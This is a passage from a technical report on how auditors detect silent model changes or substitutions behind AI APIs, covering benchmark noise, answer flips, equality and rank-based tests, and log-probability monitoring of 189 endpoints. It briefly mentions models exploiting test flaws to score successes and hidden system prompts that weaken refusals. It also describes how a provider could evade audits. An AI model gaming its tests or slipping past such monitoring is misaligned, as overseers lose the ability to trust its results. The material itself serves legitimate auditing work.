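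Published error bars can also be too narrow. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. On one such test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. It also includes a useful safeguard. The whole comparison is run on two samples from the same model, where any reported difference would be a fault in the method.

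### Equal scores, different answers

Two variants can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) call a change from right to wrong or wrong to right a flip. In most of the compressed models they tested, accuracy moved by two points or less, but 5% or more of answers could flip.

Singh found the same pattern in public records of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of flips was 12%. The two scores were equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely by chance on a test that short, and many of the records come from amateur compressions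 of 2023 models. Recent commercial compressions had fewer flips, with a median of 4.8%.

Some flips happen without any change to the model. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified Llama model, 1.3% of its results flipped, and changing the serving software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. In an 8-bit version of the model, 8.7% of results flipped, although its accuracy was 0.04 points higher than the original's. Kübler and colleagues conclude that flips are a poor sign of damage. Dutta and colleagues disagree, because in their tests models with many flips also did worse in long conversations. Whichever view is right, flips are still useful for establishing identity, because a flip rate three times that of any rerun is good evidence that something has changed, even when accuracy is nearly the same.

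Flips between successive releases can be even more common. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall, but by Cacioli's measure, 11.0% of questions were reliably easier for it and 10.3% were reliably harder. Those shares are probably too high, because the measure counts a change of two answers in ten as reliable. If both models get a question right half the time, their scores on it would differ by at least that much by chance about half the time. Still, 71% of the flagged changes were of four answers or more, which chance would produce much less often. A single run at temperature 0 missed 42% of the questions that Cacioli classed as changed.

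### Checkpoints and training seeds

Scores also vary during training and between runs of the same recipe. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a science test varied by up to 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. An evaluator with 500 questions could not reliably tell these checkpoints apart by score. The team also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training data. When a benchmark's scores varied a lot across these models, they also tended to vary a lot between checkpoints. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints better predicted how larger models would rank, which suggests that any single checkpoint's score is partly due to chance.

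Changing the random seed can matter much more in fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a model's training data for reasoning in Greek. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or recipe. The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the gap may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

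A benchmark could easily separate the low-scoring run from the other two, but it could not tell those two apart, because their scores differ by only 0.2 points even though their weights differ. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports the same problem with a very small Turkish model. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. The last 14 checkpoints, which came from several recipes, all scored between 75 and 82, so a score of 80 could have come from almost any of them.

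### When the test setup moves the score

The formulas above account only for chance and assume that both checkpoints were tested under identical conditions. Adding questions does not correct for a difference in conditions.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, concluded that the biggest source of variation is the provider serving the model, especially for open models. Among evaluators' setup choices, the scaffold around the model had the largest effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Prompts usually matter less for simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's results for gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across several prompts and temperatures, but a range that wide could be due to chance on such a short test.

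Some of the differences between providers arose because settings did not reach the model. When Epoch AI requested gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort through OpenRouter, Amazon's service never received the setting properly and performed the same at all three. An auditor who saw the "high" setting underperform there might have suspected that Amazon had substituted another model. Other providers cut off long answers or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment.

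Scores also depend on the computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI tests in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Most neighbouring checkpoints would differ by less than that.

Grading can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a small model's text, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Human judgment about what counts as success can have a similar effect. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

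Changing the answer key can also alter a ranking. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) used the saved outputs of two systems that extract relationships from documents to measure how much worse each system did when a relationship spanned several sentences. One system had the larger gap under the original answer key, and the difference looked statistically solid. Under a corrected key, the other system had the larger gap, but the difference was small enough to be a tie.

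The best protection is to run both checkpoints side by side with the same software, settings, budget and grader. OpenAI recommends this for any claim that one system outperforms another. An auditor whose only reference is a published score often cannot do this, and published scores can be uncertain, as OpenAI's changes to its GPT-6 Astra launch figures show.

### When a benchmark is the right test

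A benchmark is the right tool for finding out whether a difference matters for a task. For example, a company that plans to switch to a compressed model already knows that the weights have changed and wants to know whether the new version will make more mistakes in the company's work.

That calls for an equivalence test. The company first decides how large a loss it can tolerate, say two points, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the paired difference lies entirely within two points of zero. Finding no significant difference is not enough to show equivalence, since a small enough test will almost never detect one. At the 12% flip rate typical of Singh's records, an equivalence test with a two-point margin needs about 1,850 questions, and a one-point margin needs four times as many. These figures assume the two versions are equally accurate, and any real gap raises them.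 None of the 16 claims Singh examined had a margin set in advance. Among 309 comparisons of recent commercial compressions, 78% had too little data to show either a difference or equivalence within two points.

The benchmark questions also have to resemble the work the model will do. In Cacioli's test, Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 overall but did worse at physics, so a physics tutoring service that chose by overall score would have picked the wrong version.

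A task benchmark can also reveal faults that an identity check would miss. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller in spot checks with different serving software, which suggested a bug in the original software. An auditor who had compared only the weights would probably have approved the model.

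## Can text answers show that a different model is being served?

An auditor who collects enough text answers can usually tell when a service has replaced a model with an unrelated one. Compressed copies of the original model are much harder to detect, and some produce text that is almost indistinguishable from the original's. A substitute is also hard to detect when it produces only a small share of the answers. Common first checks, such as reading the model name in the reply or asking the model what it is, reveal little in any of these cases.

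### Names and self-descriptions

Services normally return a model name or a dated version string with each answer. The provider's software adds this label, and nothing in the weights produces or checks it. The label can therefore be wrong because the provider is lying or because it is mistaken about what its own server is running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. Its server ignored the requested model name when only one model was running.

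Version strings are still worth recording, because a new one usually means that the provider has announced a change. An unchanged string is much weaker evidence that the system is the same, since the provider can alter the system prompt, the filters or the numerical precision without updating the string.

Asking the model what it is works no better, because it can describe itself only from what it learned in training or what is in the system prompt. Developers usually quantize a model after training, so the compressed copy has learned the same things about itself as the original. Zhu and colleagues, citing *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), report that asking a model about its identity fails to reveal differences in size, version or quantization. A correct name is weak evidence, because a system prompt can supply any name and a fine-tuned variant may repeat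 the original's.

### Trained classifiers

To build a text classifier, the auditor collects many answers from two models, trains another model to predict which of the two wrote each answer, and tests it on unseen answers. Language models have recognizable patterns of wording and formatting, and Sun and colleagues showed in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) that classifiers can use them to identify a model. Zhu and colleagues report that this method needs a very large number of queries, and Cai and colleagues found that it fails to identify quantized copies.

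A quantized copy keeps the original's habits. Its token probabilities shift slightly, and one answer contains very little evidence of a shift that small.

Many answers together provide more evidence than one. Suppose a classifier labels 48% of the original model's answers and 52% of a quantized copy's answers as "quantized". It is right only 52% of the time, but an auditor who knows the 48% figure precisely could detect the four-point difference with 80% power from about 1,200 answers. Two-sample tests also pool weak evidence across answers, without requiring the auditor to guess the substitute in advance and train a classifier on it.

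### How model equality testing works

Gao and colleagues designed a two-sample test called model equality testing for this problem. It needs only text from the endpoint and from a trusted reference, and has five steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia in one of five languages.
2. Sample about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, with the same settings. Gao and colleagues used temperature 1 and stopped each answer at 50 tokens.
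3. Score how alike each pair of answers to the same prompt is.
4. Combine the scores into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which estimates how far apart the two sources are.
5. Work out how often two samples from a single source would give an MMD at least this large.

The function that scores a pair of answers is called a kernel, which has nothing to do with the low-level routines that run on graphics processors. The best one in these experiments, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers $y$ and $y'$ have the same token:

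$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and padding fills out shorter answers. For one prompt, let $\bar{k}_{PP}$ be the average score between different answers from the reference, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the same average for the endpoint, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average when one answer comes from each. The estimate is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

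If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the estimate is close to zero.

Suppose each word is one token, and the reference answers a prompt three times with "red car", "red car" and "red bus", while the endpoint gives "blue car", "blue car" and "blue bus". The three pairs of reference answers match in two, one and one positions, an average of 4/3, and the endpoint's average is also 4/3. Of the nine pairs that mix the two sources, five match in one position and four in none, an average of 5/9. The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 5/9, or about 1.56.

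To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can pool the six answers and divide them into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The real division gives 1.56, four others give 0.44, and the remaining five give −0.67. The real value is the highest, but that would happen by chance one time in ten. So the auditor cannot reject equality at the 5% level, even though one source always answers "red" and the other always answers "blue". With four answers from each source, there would be 35 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value would fall to 2.9%.

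Instead of shuffling, Gao and colleagues usually measured directly how large the MMD gets when the model hasn't changed. They drew two samples from the reference model, computed the MMD between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Shuffling gave similar statistical power and requires no extra samples.

With the Hamming kernel, MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it misses differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "red bus" and "blue car". The models never give the same answer, yet their MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only identical answers would separate them easily, but it does badly on real text because two long answers are almost never identical. Against a 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, the exact-match kernel had a power of 5%, the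 same as its intended false-accusation rate, while the Hamming kernel had 93%.

### What it detected

The test's main result is a median power of 77.4%, but power varies widely between models. This table gives the power for some of them, with ten answers per prompt from each source.

| Reference model | Watermarked copy | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
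| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

A watermark slightly changes token probabilities so that software can later identify the text as the provider's. When Gao and colleagues compared each unmodified model with itself, their test rejected equality in 4 to 7% of trials. It rejected equality in 6% of trials for the 8-bit copy of Gemma, which is within that range, so it could not distinguish the copy from the original.

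The detection rate also depends on the prompts. On English excerpts alone, the test detected the 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in 49% of trials and the 8-bit copy in 11%. On French or Spanish excerpts, it detected both copies in every trial. An auditor who knows which change to expect can try several kinds of prompt on a local copy before paying for any queries.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect than light compression. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test's power was already above 50%. This held even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning a model for one task is likely to change its answers on other tasks too.

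To compare different models, Gao and colleagues used characters instead of tokens, because each model family divides text into tokens differently. The test detected swaps between families every time. It was less reliable within the Llama family, with a power of 75% when Llama-3.1 70B replaced Llama-3.1 8B and 76% between the 8B models of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. Power was only 53% when the 8B model replaced the 70B one, which is the more profitable swap for a provider charging for the 70B model. Power was 99% when an 8-bit copy replaced the 70B model, but most customers would probably mind that swap less.

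Gao and colleagues then tested the 31 commercial endpoints, from nine providers, in the summer of 2024. An honest provider might run a model in either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all four from Perplexity. On the Wikipedia prompts, the answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Each audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

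Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may not have been serving full-precision weights. When Gao and colleagues ran the same audit on copies they had compressed themselves, it detected every 4-bit copy, but detected 8-bit copies of the two 8B models in only 0% and 12% of trials. Together AI said at the time that it used quantization, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

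### Why another team was more pessimistic

The later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that text tests are "query-intensive and fail against subtle substitutions", and recommends trusted hardware instead. This seems to contradict the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report, but that median depends heavily on the choice of models. It covers watermarked as well as quantized copies, and two of the five models have 70 billion parameters. The test detected every 4-bit and 8-bit copy of those two. Power can be very low for 8-bit copies of small models, and was below 10% for Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B in the same study.

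The median also comes from comparing tokens, but most services return plain text. An auditor then has to compare characters, and one longer or shorter word shifts every character after it. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters lowered the test's power from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit copy and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit copy. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised power to 100% and 96%, respectively. This took 1,250 answers from the endpoint and still cost less than five dollars per audit.

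The Llama-3 8B results support the complaint about queries. They also suggest that "fail" is too sweeping, since collecting five times as many answers turned a weak test into a strong one. But for a copy as close to the original as 8-bit Gemma, an auditor might need far more answers than anyone would want to pay for. A test's power on one model is a poor predictor of its power on another, so auditors should measure it on the model and the change they want to detect.

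### One answer per prompt

Asking the same question ten times uses up the auditor's budget on a few prompts and does not resemble normal use. Zhu and colleagues presented an alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. It needs only one answer per prompt from the service, so the auditor can send ordinary user questions. But the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to generate many answers locally and compare them with each answer from the service.

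The test gives each answer a single score. For each token in the answer, the auditor's copy of the model orders the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the token's rank is its place in that order. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. If a four-token answer has ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2, the logarithms are 0, 0, 1.10 and 0.69, and the score is 0.45. Zhu and colleagues compared this score with four others, including plain log probability, and found that it separated models best.

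The auditor then scores 100 local answers to the same prompt and finds the percentage that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If 62 score lower, the service's answer is at the 62nd percentile. When the service runs the claimed model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so any percentile is equally likely. Over many prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Too many high percentiles suggest that the service chooses unlikely tokens more often than the claimed model would, and too many low ones suggest that it chooses them less often.

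The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. Put the $n$ percentiles in increasing order and call them $r_1$ to $r_n$. If they were perfectly spaced, the $i$-th would fall at $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between the actual and the ideal positions, plus a small constant:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$ Four percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.39. The auditor rejects the claimed model if $\omega^2$ is larger than chance would produce 5% of the time.

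Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD by running each on 100 answers from the service. They measured power while increasing the share of answers from the altered model from 0 to 100%, then averaged it over that range. On this scale, a test that cannot detect the altered model scores about 0.05.

| Change | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
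| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, six cases | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The rank-based test was clearly better than MMD at detecting a hidden system prompt that weakened the model's refusals, and it also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. Its advantage varied for quantized copies. On programming questions, for example, MMD was slightly better at detecting the 4-bit copy of Gemma. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.

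The comparison somewhat favours the rank-based test. Both methods used 100 answers from the service, but MMD's came from ten prompts, while the rank-based test's came from 100, with 100 local answers for each prompt. Gao and colleagues had found that more prompts make MMD stronger and extra reference answers help a little. The rank-based test still has a practical advantage, because local answers are often much cheaper than an outside service's, and a method that can use many of them gets more from the same budget.

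The rank-based test is also less sensitive to small differences in formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tried both methods on live services, MMD rejected Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character into the wrong position for the Hamming kernel. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%. On two Llama endpoints, both tests rejected equality in at least 94% of trials.

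Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method on a provider that knows how it works and tries to defeat it. A pass is therefore stronger evidence against substitution by a careless or indifferent provider than by a determined one.

### When only some answers come from another model

A service may send only part of its traffic to a different model, whether to save money or by mistake. Suppose a share $q$ of answers, chosen at random, comes from a substitute. If $P$ is the claimed model's distribution and $Q$ the substitute's, the customer receives the mixture $(1-q)P + qQ$. It differs from the claimed model by

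$$(1-q)P + qQ - P = q(Q-P)$$

For example, if the claimed model begins an answer with "red" 90% of the time and the substitute does so 50% of the time, a service that uses the substitute for a fifth of requests will begin 82% of its answers with "red". The difference from the claimed model shrinks from 40 percentage points to eight.

MMD and the Cramér–von Mises statistic both measure squared distances, so the signal is proportional to $q^2$. In this example it falls by 96%, from 0.16 to 0.0064. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the squared distance is small, the number of answers their test needs for a given power is inversely proportional to it. The same scaling holds for MMD.

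| Share of answers from the substitute | Signal left | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1× |
| 50% | 25% | 4× |
| 20% | 4% | 25× |
| 10% | 1% | 100× |
| 5% | 0.25% | 400× |

An auditor who needs 250 answers to detect a complete swap would need about 6,250 if a fifth of the traffic is swapped, and 25,000 if a tenth is. With an ordinary budget, the test has almost no chance of detecting these partial swaps. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues, who also found that random substitution can escape detection.

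The calculation assumes that the choice of model does not depend on the prompt. If a service sends only certain kinds of request to a different model, as Anthropic did openly with biology questions to Claude Fable 5, the affected share may be close to 100% on one topic and zero on the rest. A test on general prompts would miss a swap that is obvious to a customer who works on that topic. It therefore makes sense to include prompts from the work the model will do.

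Averaging over all the answers is also not the only option. In a mixture most answers are perfectly normal and a few come from another model, so the auditor can look for those few individually. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the claimed model, which the auditor again runs locally. A token's surprisal $s_t$ is minus its log probability. The model's own probabilities also give the average surprisal $H_t$ to expect at that position, and its variance $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the whole answer is

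$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An answer from the claimed model should usually score near zero. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the surprisal at each position has a standard deviation of 1. If the tokens are on average 0.3 more surprising than expected, the answer scores 3. A small but steady difference is easier to see in longer answers.

Providers often choose their own temperature and other sampling settings, which makes every answer a little more or less surprising than the auditor would expect. To allow for this, Mei and colleagues try a range of temperatures and use the one at which the scores average closest to zero. They then count the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, they run the claimed model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and take the most lenient result, so that none of them triggers a false alarm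 more than about 5% of the time.

For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the test needed more than seven unusual answers out of 200 to detect a substitute. If 10% of the traffic comes from a substitute, it gives about 20 of the 200 answers. Halving the substitute's share halves the expected number of its unusual answers, but would cut the signal in an averaging test to a quarter.

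This table gives the power to detect several substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and 10% substitution. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another sibling | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
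| Qwen3.6-27B, previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

An unrelated model is easy to catch even at this low rate. The previous release of the same model is harder to catch, and the method's power depends on who serves it. With 400 requests, power against the outside provider's copy rose to 62% on short answers and 93% on long ones. Power never exceeded 7% against long answers from the developer's own platform, even with 25% substitution. An auditor who tested the method only on the outside provider's copy would have badly overestimated its power.

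Mei and colleagues also tried adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests on the short answers. Both had zero power at 10% substitution with 200 requests, which is close to what the mixture calculation predicts. The task was also harder than in the tests' original experiments, because they had to accept every configuration listed as acceptable. Both tests are very sensitive to settings such as temperature, so their thresholds had to be very high.

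*API-TAIL* is a poor choice for detecting compression because its list of acceptable configurations includes 4-bit and 8-bit weights. When answers were short, it flagged at most 1.3% of audits of endpoints serving 4-bit weights. A customer who objects to a 4-bit copy needs a different test, or at least a list that excludes 4-bit weights.

### Closed models and agents

The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both require the claimed model's weights, which rules out most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Model equality testing needs only samples, so an auditor can compare a reseller with the developer's official service, as Zhang and colleagues did with the shadow APIs, or compare an official service with its own earlier answers.

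*KBF* (2026) also tests resellers against the official service, comparing models by the limits of their knowledge. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a provider, and it accepted all 16 endpoints that were running the right model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents. The detection result is impressive, but 16 correct acceptances are too few to show that false accusations are rare. A test that wrongly rejected 17% of honest services would still pass 16 in a row about one time in 20.

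All these methods need the model's text, which software for AI agents often does not return. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that several common systems discard the text when a model calls a tool and return only a structured action, such as a command to search a database. The paper instead uses how a model chooses and calls its tools as evidence of which model is running.

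## How small a change can an outsider detect?

In laboratory tests on small open models, an outsider could often detect one extra training step on a single example. That is a much smaller change than the 8-bit compression that text comparisons sometimes missed. The most sensitive methods use only the first token of each reply and compare the endpoint with its past behaviour.

### Log probability tracking

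Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding on the server, so an auditor can't detect a model change by checking whether the values match last week's. Chauvin and colleagues compare averages instead, in five steps.

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities that come with it. Services that offer them return between 5 and 20, for the most likely tokens.
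2. Do this several times to build a reference set, and again later to build a second set. The laboratory tests used ten responses in each.
3. Fill in the gaps. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set, and calculate how far the averages have moved.
5. Check whether chance could explain the movement by pooling the responses and splitting them at random, which is called a permutation test.

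If $n$ tokens appear in the lists, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the two sets, the movement is the mean absolute difference:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.00 in the reference set and −0.52, −1.10 and −2.03 later. The differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03, so $S$ is 0.05. If the random splits almost never reach 0.05, the endpoint has probably changed.

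A shift of 0.05 in log probability would raise a token's probability from 30% to about 31.5%. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 15,000 answers from each period to detect this change reliably. With log probabilities, the auditor can read the token's probability directly from every response and has only small rounding variations to average out.

The wording of the prompt hardly matters, because fine-tuning and quantization usually change weights throughout the model. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, raised the AUC by only about one percentage point over the one-letter prompt "x".

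### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are almost identical to the original and others are badly damaged. The alterations are of three kinds:

- fine-tuning, either of all the weights or with LoRA, for between 1 and 512 steps on one example each;
- pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, from about one in 1,000 up to all of them;
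- random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation between 0.00003 and 1.

They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants. The fine-tuning examples came from real conversations with GPT-4. Models like these already produce similar text, so training on those examples should change them only subtly.

The two alternative methods were model equality testing and a set of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each comparison used ten samples per prompt from the original and ten from the variant.

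| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are calculated at GPT-4.1's prices for an auditor who sends each prompt once an hour, so ten new responses take ten hours to collect. Even small costs matter when monitoring is continuous. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

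The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap a good deal, so the overall AUC is weak evidence that tracking is more accurate. Tracking's advantage is clearer for the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning had removed one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions reached 0.9 only when pruning had removed one weight in 16, and model equality testing only when pruning had removed half.

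Live services may be harder to monitor than these laboratory copies. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their prompts with random traffic to create realistic noise, but they used only one type of processor. A commercial provider may spread requests across several types, which adds more variation.

### Why LoRA changes are harder to see

LoRA variants were the hardest to detect for every method. Chauvin and colleagues used the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) to measure how far each kind of fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model.

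| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 16 | $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 256 | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |

It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that full fine-tuning can change a weight matrix in any direction, while a rank-8 LoRA can combine only eight simple patterns. If the full update combines patterns of strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its length is the square root of the sum of all the $\sigma_i^2$. The best rank-8 approximation keeps only the first eight terms, so it is shorter.

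This can explain only part of the gap. The model's largest attention matrices are 896 by 896. Even if an update spread its strength evenly over all 896 patterns, the best rank-8 approximation would be only about 11 times shorter than the full update, but the measured gap after one step is about 3,000-fold. Another likely reason is that LoRA training normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so their product also starts at zero and grows slowly at first.

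The experiment also used the same very low learning rate for both methods. People usually train LoRAs at much higher rates, so ordinary LoRA variants should be easier to detect than these.

### Monitoring 189 live endpoints

A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run every hour, would produce about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Live monitoring therefore needs a much stricter rule than a single laboratory comparison.

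Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months in total, and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each run of 24 responses with the 24 before it. They flagged a suspected change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

An $S$ of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. This is 20 times the movement in the worked example, so the live results do not use the method's full sensitivity and probably miss many small changes. The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints.

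| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
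| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

On average, an endpoint had slightly less than one large change a year. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. Hyperbolic's endpoints also had none, but that could easily be luck because only one or two changes would be expected in so short a time.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but these models also appear to have changed more often. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models, open models changed about 1.1 times per endpoint-year and closed ones about 0.3 times. Most of the companies serving the open models had not developed them, which may explain the gap better than openness does.

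Nobody outside the providers knows what happened in these 37 cases. Chauvin and colleagues had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Some of the 37 changes look more serious than others. On Crusoe's DeepSeek-R1 endpoint, a different token became the most likely one. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint, so there may have been closer to 35 separate events.

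The biggest practical limit is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned. A provider can also raise the method's cost by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognize the prompt "x" and return saved log probabilities, which would force auditors to use longer and more varied prompts.

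### Border inputs

Most services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first output tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

At temperature 0 a model gives most prompts the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights leaves that token in the lead. With a tie, even a tiny change can decide which token wins. Suppose an update raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. At temperature $T$, that token's probability becomes

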